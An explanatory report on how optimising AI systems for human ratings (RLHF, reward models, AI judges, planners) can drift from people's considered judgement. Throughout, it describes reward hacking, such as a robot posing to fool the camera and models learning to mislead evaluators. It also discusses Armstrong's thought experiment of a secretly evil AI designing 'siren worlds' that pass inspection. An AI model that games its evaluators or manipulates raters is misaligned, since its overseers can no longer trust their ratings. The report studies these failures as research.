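# Fidelity to human judgement in AI systems optimised for human evaluation

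## What it means to train an AI on a person's evaluation

Developers often optimise AI systems for human evaluation. People compare or score a system's outputs, and developers then adjust the system to raise the scores, or search its possible outputs for ones that score higher. This process accounts for much of the way chatbots talk. Fidelity to human judgement is the degree to which highly rated outputs are also ones the rater would endorse if they knew the relevant facts, had time to think and were free of manipulation. Ratings often agree with this more considered judgement at first, but they can diverge from it as the optimisation gets stronger.

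### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

In June 2017, researchers at two AI companies, OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method for teaching simulated robots by having people choose between pairs of short videos. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes this among the method's weaknesses and reports that the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the people watching could judge depth. Training made motions that looked like grasps more common because they won comparisons, which could happen without the robot intending to fool anyone.

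In this case, the evaluator is the person who watches the clips. The output is what the robot does, and the outcome is the state of the world afterwards, here an object that the hand does not hold. The rating is the choice the evaluator actually makes after seeing the clips from one camera angle. Developers train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict these ratings so that it can supply scores when the evaluator is absent. Researchers call the system being optimised the policy.

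An evaluator who could have seen the scene from the other side would have given a different rating. That second rating is the evaluator's considered judgement, and it was never available during training.

### Why developers ask people at all

Some goals are hard to write down precisely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the paper that sets out the method, gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Someone would have to express "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula that roughly captures the idea will often reward behaviour that scores well on the formula without satisfying the person. People could instead show the robot what to do, but they can't easily demonstrate a movement for a body that has many joints and is shaped nothing like a human's.

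People can still often recognise success. The OpenAI researchers used about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They also spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, using the robot's backward roll, its height and a couple of other terms. The formula also produced a backflip, but they found it much less elegant.

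Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) made this observation an explicit assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*: for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. If so, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. They conceded exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking a bare answer may take as much work as finding it, though checking an explanation is usually easier than producing one. The robot hand fits the assumption imperfectly. Judging a grasp is far easier than performing one with an unfamiliar arm, but only if the evaluator has a decent view of it. In tasks harder than grasping, what the evaluator can't see becomes a much larger problem.

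### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) derives that reward from people's ratings, in three steps.

Developers begin by collecting comparisons. An evaluator sees two video clips, or two answers from a language model to the same question, and picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to absolute scores because people gave more consistent judgements, and their contractors needed only three to five seconds for an average pair. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

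The next step is to fit the reward model. For a chatbot this is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its reading of a question and an answer into a single number, $r$. The standard way to connect those numbers with people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

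Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The formula then predicts that the evaluator will choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. If the evaluator chooses A, the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce) is $-\ln 0.73$, or about 0.31. If they choose B, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the scores more. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, and a high score means nothing by itself. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win, and the comparison data determine only that gap.

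Christiano and colleagues corrected for human error by assuming that the evaluator answers at random one time in ten, because people make slips even when one clip is plainly better. Under that assumption, the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers a given clip cannot exceed 95%. The correction is sensible for slips, but it does nothing about the robot hand, because everyone who looks through that camera makes the same mistake. The reward model is trained to predict evaluators' judgements, so it will learn to predict that mistake too.

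In the last step the developers train the policy to score highly with the reward model. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an update makes answers that score well more likely in future. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

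Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy from before this step. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the probabilities they give to answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that difference is penalised. The penalty is needed because the reward model is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. If the penalty is too weak, training can raise the policy's score while making its answers worse, which researchers call overoptimisation.

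The reward model is used to save human time. The backflipping robot trained on about 70 hours of simulated experience with less than an hour of human attention, and across the experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did. But the reward model may mispredict the ratings. Christiano and colleagues ran one test in which they collected every comparison at the start of training. The "evaluator" was a program with access to the true game score, so the ratings themselves were faultless. On the video game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which led to endless rallies, because the reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps with that sort of error. It would not have helped with the hand, where the ratings were wrong and the reward model may have predicted them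 perfectly.

Some later methods drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, adjusts the policy using the comparisons themselves, so the target is still what evaluators chose.

### When an AI judge gives the ratings

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about a dollar or more, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. So developers often use a language model as the judge instead. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, popularised the practice in 2022 under the name Constitutional AI. In its version, as Lambert describes it, the judge receives a question, two answers marked A and B, and a written principle, and picks the answer that is better and closer to the principle. With early models, the developers checked whether "A" or "B" had the higher probability as the next word. Now the judge more commonly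 writes out its reasoning first. Developers then use the verdicts to train a reward model, as they would with human verdicts, or use the judge's score directly as the reward.

How these judges compare with ordinary reward models is not quite settled. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) says judges that write critiques are more accurate and more transparent, while Lambert still places them behind ordinary reward models on reward-modelling benchmarks. Their errors also differ from people's. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI data has low noise and high bias. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but bias does not. Documented biases include judges favouring their own writing and some judges favouring longer answers.

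The person whose judgement matters is the same as before, but there is now one more step between that person and the policy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the new target as a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. The extra step may not always reduce fidelity, because an AI judge that reads a long program line by line could come closer to what the person would say on reflection than the person's own quick look does.

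### How developers combine the signals in 2026

Developers have moved beyond the recipe that made RLHF famous. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose methods it carried over to ChatGPT, in only three stages. It used about 10,000 examples of good answers, then comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Since late 2024 developers have added large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests, and the result is the reward. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model mainly on such checks and then, in a final round, mixed them with preference reward models for general questions. In many 2026 recipes, developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then merge their skills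 into one model. According to Lambert, Kimi K3 came from nine such specialists and DeepSeek V4 from more than ten, though methods vary considerably between laboratories.

The training signal depends on the task. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assigns reward models to preferences that are hard to write as rules, automatic checks to final answers with a known solution, and AI judges to cases such as proofs, where a correct answer can take many forms. Some methods combine these signals. For example, *RLBFF* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, trains reward models that can score an answer against any principle the user names.

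Rubrics, which are checklists written for a single prompt, have become a common compromise for open-ended tasks. An AI judge marks each item, and the training program combines the marks into one reward. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five artefacts for a museum exhibition on ancient mysteries. One item requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which anyone can count. Another requires the answer to convey intrigue and mystery, which the rubric also labels a "hard rule". The list makes the standard easier to inspect, but much of it still depends on taste. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that training pushes a model to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writer intended.

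Automatic checks remove the camera-angle sort of error for whatever they cover, but someone still has to decide what to check. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes that a test of correctness does not settle what else to reward, such as style, length or consistency, or by how much. Wang and colleagues note that a check on the final answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound derivation. A person who saw both would usually rate the derivation higher.

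### Training, sampling and planning

Developers can optimise a system's answers against an evaluation without training the system. Training changes the system itself. After many updates, the policy produces high-scoring answers by default, and nobody needs to consult the reward model when the policy is in use.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to one question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This process does not change the model. Lambert notes that expensive tiers of chatbots often use related techniques. In rejection sampling, developers also sample answers this way, commonly 10 to 30 or more per prompt, but then train the model on the highest-scoring ones.

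A planner simulates possible courses of action and carries out the one it predicts the evaluator would rate highest. To do this, it needs a model of how the world responds to its actions and a way to predict the evaluator's ratings. Go-playing programs plan in roughly this way, but they aim to win rather than to gain a person's approval. Leike and colleagues include how far ahead a system plans and how many continuations it simulates among the settings that raise its performance, and they warn that higher performance can bring more surprising unintended behaviour.

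All three methods could have produced the robot hand's trick. In training, the robot has to try the pose by chance and receive good ratings for it before it learns to use the pose regularly. With best-of-N, the pose can be selected only if it appears among the N attempts, so a small N gives some protection against outputs that the unaltered system would hardly ever produce. A planner with an accurate model of the camera could predict that a hand in front of the lens will look like a grasp, and choose that pose on its first attempt, before any evaluator has seen it.

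## How fidelity to the evaluator differs from capability

Capability here means how well a system achieves whatever developers optimise it for. If they optimise it for ratings, a more capable system gets higher ratings, regardless of what those ratings are worth to the person who gives them. For example, a planner that finds the robot hand's pose on its first attempt gets a high rating sooner than a robot that has to find the pose by chance, but it is no better at picking things up.

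Fidelity is about what they are worth. Take the simple case in which an evaluator either approves an output or doesn't. Write $H=1$ if they actually approve it, and $J=1$ if their considered judgement, informed and unmanipulated, would be to approve it. The fidelity of a system $\pi$ is then

$$F(\pi) = P_{y\sim\pi}\big(J=1 \mid H=1\big)$$

or in words, the share of the system's approved outputs that the evaluator would still approve on reflection. For graded scores, the gap between the average rating and the average considered judgement does a similar job. Both measures cover the outputs that the optimised system produces, and this matters a great deal. An evaluator might judge 99% of ordinary outputs correctly, and fidelity could still be close to zero if optimisation has concentrated the system's outputs in the other 1%.

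### Where the errors come in

The chain runs from considered judgement to rating, from rating to reward model, and from reward model to trained system. The rating can depart from considered judgement because the evaluator is rushed, biased, misled or ignorant of something. The reward model can then mispredict the rating, because developers train it on a limited set of comparisons. If $R$ is the predicted probability of approval, the total gap splits in two:

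$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-J] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[H-J]}_{\text{rating error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[R-H]}_{\text{prediction error}}$$

Suppose the reward model predicts that the evaluator will approve 90% of a system's answers. The evaluator approves 84%, but would approve only 60% on reflection. Of the 30-point gap between predicted approval and approval on reflection, the reward model's errors account for 6 points and the evaluator's for 24. More ratings from the same evaluator under the same conditions could remove the reward model's errors, but not the evaluator's.

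Training determines which outputs the averages above cover. It can also add an error if the system picks up a habit that happens to score well on the training questions but not elsewhere. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) treats the reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious part, and gives an example in which RLHF lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. The more aggressive the optimisation, the more the spurious part can dominate which answers are selected.

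Developers may not notice errors in the middle of the chain. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some comparisons before training reward models on them. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the models' accuracy at predicting choices by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at about 16% swapped for a small model and 33% for a larger one. Wu then used these models to pick the highest-scoring of N candidate answers (best-of-N sampling), and measured quality with a reward model trained on clean labels. The benefit shrank as more labels were swapped and vanished at 50%, though at that point the labels are random and low accuracy would also reveal the problem. Even at 50%, the top score rose with N, because adding candidates never lowers the best score, so a rising score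 is not a reliable sign of quality.

### Capability, obedience and interests

A failure of capability and a failure of fidelity can look the same from outside, since the evaluator gets a bad output in both cases, but they respond differently to more optimisation. Further training on the same ratings will probably improve a robot that drops the object because its control is clumsy, whereas it will make a robot that poses in front of the camera better at posing.

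The posing robot also obeys the literal rating perfectly, so obedience can't be the same as fidelity. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values. Ratings are a form of revealed preference, which is inferred from people's choices, while considered judgement is close to what Gabriel calls ideal preference. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) illustrates the difference with the example that someone may click on a link when the click neither benefits them nor reflects their values.

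Fidelity to an evaluator's judgement can differ from serving the evaluator's interests. A climber who fully understands the danger of climbing without a rope may still want help planning a route. Helping is faithful to the climber's considered judgement, though it may not be good for them. Fidelity also does not protect third parties if the evaluator, fully informed and calm, wants to harm them.

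Suppose a chess program finds a queen sacrifice that wins in twelve moves, but the evaluator, a club player who wants the program to win, thinks it is a blunder. Playing the move goes against the evaluator's rating but is still faithful, because they would approve after seeing the twelve moves. If the line is too deep for them to follow, they could still learn who won, which is a relevant fact. A program that plays only moves the evaluator rates highly will miss the sacrifice, and Christiano has argued that decisions made this way are limited by the weaker of agent and overseer. $F$ doesn't include this loss because it counts only approved outputs. Measuring missed opportunities also requires counting the good outputs that the evaluator rejects.

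An evaluator who is mistaken about a fact is easier to deal with. If they believe that antibiotics cure colds and mark down an answer that denies it, the answer they marked down is still the faithful one. Other mistakes don't come from a missing fact. A commenter on *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a 2023 dialogue between Eli Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of asking people how much society should spend to save one child from leukaemia. Most will say there is no limit, because any other answer sounds heartless. They would probably change their answer after thinking about the other children the same money could save.

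The hardest case is an evaluator whose views the AI has changed. Considered judgement excludes manipulation, but someone has to say which changes count as manipulation. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or logical error. An altruist would call the effect brainwashing before reading the novel and insight afterwards. One proposed test for manipulation is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content, as a drug might. Carlsmith finds this too narrow, because some messages might take over a mind through their content. The test also catches things people don't object to, such as growing attached to whichever town they were born in.

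According to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), methods that assume fixed preferences can implicitly reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the AI too cautious. The definition of fidelity used here doesn't solve this problem either. It clearly rules out lying to the evaluator, but it is much less clear how it applies to an AI that spends a year changing its evaluator's mind with true statements.

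### When approval rises and accuracy does not

Questions with known answers avoid most of these difficulties, because the considered judgement is to approve right answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 100 such questions before and after training on an evaluator's approval, and gets the same 60 right each time, so that only the way it presents its answers has changed.

| | Before training | After training |
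|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 50 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 84% |
| False-positive rate | 25% | 70% |
| Approved answers that are right ($F$) | 83% | 67% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.58 | 0.31 |

The model has become better at winning approval, which is what developers optimised, but its ability to answer the questions hasn't changed. The training did some good because the evaluator now accepts six more right answers, but they also accept eighteen more wrong ones. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the evaluator approves, has nearly tripled.

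A developer who sees only the approval rate can't tell any of this, because the rate mixes three quantities. If $p$ is the share of answers that are right, and the evaluator approves a fraction $t$ of the right ones and $f$ of the wrong ones, then

$$\text{approval} = p\,t + (1-p)\,f$$

After training this is $0.6 \times 0.933 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.84$. A model that answered 84% of questions correctly, judged by an evaluator who never made a mistake, would also score 0.84. Telling the two models apart requires checking the answers without relying on the evaluator. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) does this with reading-comprehension and programming questions that a computer can mark, and reports correctness, approval, evaluation error and false positives separately. It compares false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training,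 so that a change in which questions it fails can't distort the result.

The last row of the table measures the evaluator as a judge. The biochemist Brian Matthews introduced the coefficient in 1975 for checking predictions about protein structure. If $a$ is the approval rate, and $p$, $t$ and $f$ mean the same as before, it is

$$(t-f)\,\sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-p)}{a\,(1-a)}}$$

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth scores 0, and one who is always wrong scores −1. Before training, $a$ and $p$ are both 0.6, so the square root is 1 and the coefficient is $0.83-0.25$, or 0.58. It is more informative than the judge's accuracy, which falls only from 80% to 68%. Approving everything would give 60%, so 68% is worse than it sounds.

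The coefficient also has a weakness, because it depends on the share of answers that are right. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the evaluator approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the coefficient would drop from 0.58 to 0.42, even though the evaluator would be no worse at telling right from wrong. So the coefficient is best for comparing evaluators on the same answers, or on sets with the same share of right ones, as here.

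Some definitions of failure do not cover this example. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a reward a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as the model before training. It counts optimising that proxy as reward hacking only if the true reward ends up lower than the base policy's. Accuracy here stayed at 60%, so this example does not qualify. The evaluator is still worse off, because one in three approved answers is now wrong, up from one in six.

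### Whether there is a stable judgement to be faithful to

All this assumes that the evaluator has a considered judgement. Wu tested something close to this assumption with 50 online participants, who compared pairs of AI answers and then had to justify their choice on a new page. Four times per participant, the page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to object in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant, who had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, praised the other answer's "specific and accurate" information, although that answer contained factual errors.

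Psychologists call this choice blindness. It clearly undermines the use of people's explanations to check their ratings. It is weaker evidence that people have no preference, because the page showed only one answer, so noticing the swap also depended on memory. Some justifications matched the original choice even though the participant reported nothing odd, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of the manipulation. The stakes were also low. In the earlier studies that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the swaps when the choices concerned their own moral and political attitudes, compared with 9% here. But some of those studies found that people later acted on the choice they had not made. AI judges can also be unreliable. When an experimenter openly pressed thirteen language models to change a choice, the median model did so 91% of the time.

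Evaluators with more expertise and time don't necessarily agree either. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten AI safety researchers score 135 research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Preferences from the solo round matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall, only for judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence. Those matched 68% of the time.

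The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that one such confident researcher scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers match the label on these pairs 77% of the time, while the best AI model matched it 60% of the time. The 77% figure applies to clear cases left after heavy filtering, and agreement on safety proposals in general is a good deal lower. Researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is not much for a considered judgement.

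In the recorded discussions, 32% of disagreements came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work, which more time and information should fix. Another 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and experiments might eventually settle these. But 21% came from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, which two people can do even when both know everything relevant. Fidelity is always to a particular evaluator, and this last kind of disagreement doesn't show that either person lacks a stable view.

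*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those even if it shifts with the wording of the question. This is a reason to expect that unstable ratings still reflect something stable. Carlsmith is more doubtful about how far this goes. A version of a person with full information might need a mind so much larger than a human one that its verdicts would seem alien, and the person might reasonably hesitate to defer to it. This worry matters little for the robot hand, because any sensible way of informing the evaluator leads to the same verdict. On open-ended questions about what is worth wanting, different ways of informing the evaluator may lead to different verdicts, and fidelity is then well defined only where those verdicts agree.

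### Whether biased ratings cost a little or a lot

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, partly because human raters make systematic errors. He says that a system that learned and maximised their ratings perfectly would kill them. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Tyre asks why the result should be so extreme, since a reward model that is wrong in some cases might lose value only in those cases.

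Wentworth replies that an approximate reward model is fine as long as it is approximately right everywhere. This has a short proof. Let $J$ now be a graded score, and suppose that $R$ is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any output the optimiser can reach. If $\hat y$ is the output with the highest $R$ and $y^*$ is the one with the highest $J$, then

$$J(\hat y)\;\ge\; R(\hat y)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; R(y^*)-\varepsilon \;\ge\; J(y^*)-2\varepsilon$$

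If a reward model scores outputs out of 100 and is never wrong by more than 3 points, the output a perfect optimiser chooses will be at most 6 points worse than the best one. But suppose the reward model scores a million outputs correctly and gives 100 to one more that deserves 0. Its average error is negligible, yet a perfect optimiser will choose the worthless output if none of the others deserves 100.

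Wentworth thinks that human ratings contain errors of this second kind. In one of his mild, everyday examples, queues take up 95% of a day at a theme park but perhaps 30% of the memory, so ratings collected afterwards undercount them. Under much stronger optimisation, he imagines an AI that perfects what a camera will show the rater, with no constraint on what it does to the rest of the world. Tyre accepts that a reward model is dangerous if it is wildly wrong in some region, but is unsure how far real training would push a system into such a region. Wentworth himself makes one exception, for errors among outputs that both $R$ and $J$ rate very low. These can be harmless because optimisation is unlikely to lead to such outputs.

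Limiting how far training moves a system helps somewhat. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that if the reward's errors lie within a range of width $M$, and the trained system's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is $d$, the average error can change by at most $M\sqrt{d/2}$. For scores between 0 and 1, $M$ is at most 2, so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.2. A divergence of 0.5 raises the limit to 1, the largest average error possible between two such scores.

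That guarantee needs bounded errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) finds that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are unusually common, the score can rise through error alone despite a divergence penalty. In other cases true value grows without limit despite the errors. A commenter on the dialogue raises this against Wentworth, using a model in which the score is true value plus an error. Another commenter objects that such a model assumes the score contains some true value everywhere. The robot hand supports the objection, since the rating of its pose contained no information about grasping.

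The best evidence for Tyre's milder view comes from how training works. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse policy gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, and prove that reward errors on initially improbable outputs have a negligible effect. Some errors even help, because training can get stuck on a mediocre answer that starts out more likely than the best one, and a reward that wrongly marks the mediocre answer down speeds up progress. The proofs cover a simplified model with one prompt and exact gradients, and the threshold for counting as improbable gets exponentially stricter as training continues. A reward model can therefore be badly wrong about outputs that training is unlikely to reach without doing much harm, although this protection becomes less reliable with longer training and a planner lacks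 it entirely.

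## Searching for the outcome a person would rate highest

Ordinary training seldom reaches outputs that start out very improbable, but a planner can find them directly. In 2014 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong described an extreme case, a thought experiment in which a person inspects whole future worlds and the one they like best becomes real. He was responding partly to a proposal by Paul Christiano, who later helped develop learning from human comparisons.

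### Christiano's idealised reflection

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term indirect normativity for giving an AI its goal by describing a process that would arrive at the right goal. Christiano (2012) tried to make such a process mathematically precise in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. *Indirect decision theory* expresses the idea by equating a world's utility (a number for how desirable it is) with the value a person would put on it after ideal reflection, which is close to what this report means by considered judgement.

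The definition starts with detailed scans of one real person's brain and uses a brute-force search to find a mathematical model that accounts for them. It then places the simulated person in a hypothetical environment with a computer of unlimited power. They can use it to make themselves comfortable, create colleagues and simulate entire worlds, including the real one with the AI in it. When they have thought for as long as they need, the process outputs a number, and the real AI acts to make that number as high as possible.

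No real computer could run this process, but the AI only has to reason about what it would probably output, much as people can be fairly sure that it would give torture a low number. A commenter on Christiano's summary, *Formalizing value extrapolation* (2012), doubts that the AI could do even that. If the definition contained the brain scans only in a scrambled form that nobody could unscramble in practice, people would still know that torture scores badly, because they know what the definition is for, but an AI working from the formula alone could not find out. The commenter thinks that an early AI with limited computing power might do little better with the scans unscrambled.

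Other commenters worry that the simulated person might go mad, procrastinate for ever or drift away from their original values. Christiano concedes that their values might drift in one way, because someone who realised that they were in a hypothetical situation might change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. He didn't recommend running an AI with this goal, but claimed that it was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences.

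### A world designed to pass inspection

Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) begins with a superintelligent AI that is secretly evil. Its developers have restricted it to designing future worlds and showing them to a person, each with a plan for bringing that world about. If the person approves a world, its plan works perfectly. The AI must do all this honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

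The person judges each world by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include the person's values and everything they do to apply them, such as how they follow up a first impression, which measures they use to summarise what they see, and any plan for finding out what the world is really like. The AI searches for a world that meets all these criteria while containing as much misery as possible, which Armstrong calls a siren world.

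He describes one that he thinks would work on him. It would look complicated and frightening at first, but hint at something worth a closer look. As he kept looking, it would seem to confirm his half-formed ideas about a good life and lead him to new ones, and every doubt would end in another confirmation. He could spend years on it and feel wiser throughout. Time to think normally brings a rating closer to considered judgement, but here it moves the rating further away, because the thing he is thinking about is manipulating him.

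### Taking away the designer

The evil AI is in the argument only to show that siren worlds are possible. If a superintelligence could design one, that world is already among the possible worlds, and a search through all of them will find it even if nobody means any harm.

Such a search would also find worlds that are both very attractive and very good, which Armstrong calls eutopias. But he expects the top scores to go to "marketing worlds", which the search selects purely for how well they win over the inspector. Unlike a siren world, where the designer deliberately included hidden misery, a marketing world may be bad only as a side effect. Its people might spend nearly all their time announcing their happiness in case somebody was watching, which happy people in a eutopia would not do.

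In the comments, Armstrong turns this into a contest between two superintelligences that both know the scale on which an observer will score their worlds. One has a population of happy, independent people and does not compel them to do anything. The other has puppets that no outside observer can tell from people, and it controls everything they do and appear to feel. The second ought to win because it can adjust every gesture to suit the scale.

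More checks do not clearly help. If developers filter the worlds with a summary score, run a deeper automated check on the survivors and then take a brief look themselves, the search will favour worlds that pass the summary, pass the check and charm the developers. The whole argument can be set out like this:

1. A person's inspection criteria are much simpler than the world they inspect.
2. Some terrible worlds satisfy those criteria.
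3. A world can gain in apparent goodness by giving up real goodness.
4. An unrestricted search returns the worlds with the highest scores.
5. So the search is likely to return a world that is much worse than it looks.

### What simple criteria can miss

A person's criteria are simpler than a universe, so many different worlds will get the same score. This is harmful only if the criteria miss something important. A bathroom scale is far simpler than a human body and still gets its weight right. Armstrong concedes that perfect criteria would be safe, although anyone who had them would already have solved the problem of specifying human values. One commenter suggests requiring the designs in an open format, so that inspectors or other AIs could check whether the inhabitants are puppets. This would help if they understood minds well enough to recognise puppets, but the search would then favour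 worlds that pass this test too.

It is harder to establish that terrible worlds could pass. Armstrong returned to this in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (2019), where he argues that people can take in only a finite set of descriptions, and a much smaller set without a fundamental change in their values. A powerful AI could therefore make the hellish parts of a world too complex to describe to them. This shows that some facts about a world are beyond description, but not that the worst facts are among them. Armstrong's own example of a hellworld, one with large numbers of tortured simulations, takes only a few words to describe. The inspector's difficulty would be finding the simulations in a whole universe, or recognising a computation as a mind in pain, and this seems hard enough that an inspector could miss the suffering.

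### Whether seeming good costs real goodness

One commenter argues that the things people value go together. Someone who orders a fast, efficient and durable car without mentioning aerodynamics won't get one shaped like a brick, because drag would make it slower and less efficient. Similarly, a society with excellent education, freedom and fairly distributed wealth would probably have little crime, and an AI would have to do extra work to add crime to it.

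A commenter had suggested that a world chosen for low rates of abortion would also have less poverty and disease. Armstrong replies that a world can be good in two ways, but the best world in one way need not be good in the other. Resources are finite, so the world with the most bananas probably has no apples. Armstrong thinks the world chosen for low rates of abortion would have no conception at all, or no humans.

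The car example works because air resistance connects a car's shape to its speed, whether or not the buyer has thought of it. Once an AI controls people's faces, how happy they look is not connected as firmly to how happy they are, so Armstrong seems right about a world of puppets. The commenter's argument is stronger for worlds that ordinary humans would have to build and live in, because faking an improvement across a whole society could easily be harder than making a real one.

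In *damiensnyder's shortform*, the forum user damiensnyder at first thought that a good world was more likely than a bad one to seem optimal, and then came across a comment proposing a related test for image classifiers, which was to find the image a classifier rates as most cat-like and see whether it looks like a cat. With ordinary classifiers, an unrestricted search tends to produce noise or odd textures that are clearly not a cat, though classifiers trained to resist such images do better. People may be much harder to fool than classifiers.

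### Whether anyone would run such a search

One commenter points out that there are far too many possible worlds to find even a very good one by searching through them, and that the practical danger is an AI that works out what a person would rate highest and designs it. Armstrong considers a similar case in which people ask an AI to simulate the consequences of its choice, glance at the result and then approve or reject it.

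Christiano objects that the argument doesn't describe his proposal. His brute-force searches looked for formal descriptions of physics and of human brains, not for good worlds, and he sees no reason to make the search more powerful than the evaluation. In his version, the simulated people have unlimited computing power and can watch the AI's reasoning before they choose a number. Armstrong answers that a powerful search requires only a powerful AI, while an evaluation good enough to withstand it would amount to solving the alignment problem. He adds that Christiano's post was only part of his motivation and that the problem affects optimisation in general. Christiano replies that neither the search nor the evaluation requires an AI when both are part of a hypothetical process.

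Christiano seems right about his own proposal, at least as a definition. But people who evaluate real AI systems have limited computing power and time, so the search can easily be stronger than their evaluation.

### Rare worlds with high scores

A siren world needs both its misery and a vast infrastructure to hide it, so it should be more complicated than a world that is simply happy. Armstrong raises this objection himself and accepts that eutopias may well outnumber siren worlds. One commenter adds that an AI running a siren world would need to have seduction among its aims, which may take more detail to specify than concern for people.

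Armstrong replies that siren worlds are rare, but that their rarity is no protection when the search picks the top scorer. This argument is convincing for marketing worlds, which score high by definition, but less so for siren worlds. Hidden misery does nothing to raise a world's score and uses up resources that could have improved its appearance, so a siren world may pass inspection and still rank below the best eutopias.

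Another commenter doubts that bad worlds are rare. Developers may be more likely to build an AI that is slightly wrong about human values than one that is right. Futures run by slightly wrong AIs could then be common, and they might look excellent. If so, Armstrong's remedies may fail, because they all depend on deceptive worlds being rare.

### Accepting a world that is good enough

Armstrong's main remedy is to satisfice, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. The inspector could accept any world they would call "really great", and then choose at random among those. If a million worlds pass and one of them is a marketing world with the top score, a random choice has a one-in-a-million chance of picking it, while a search for the maximum always picks it. Quantilizers similarly choose at random from a top fraction of the options.

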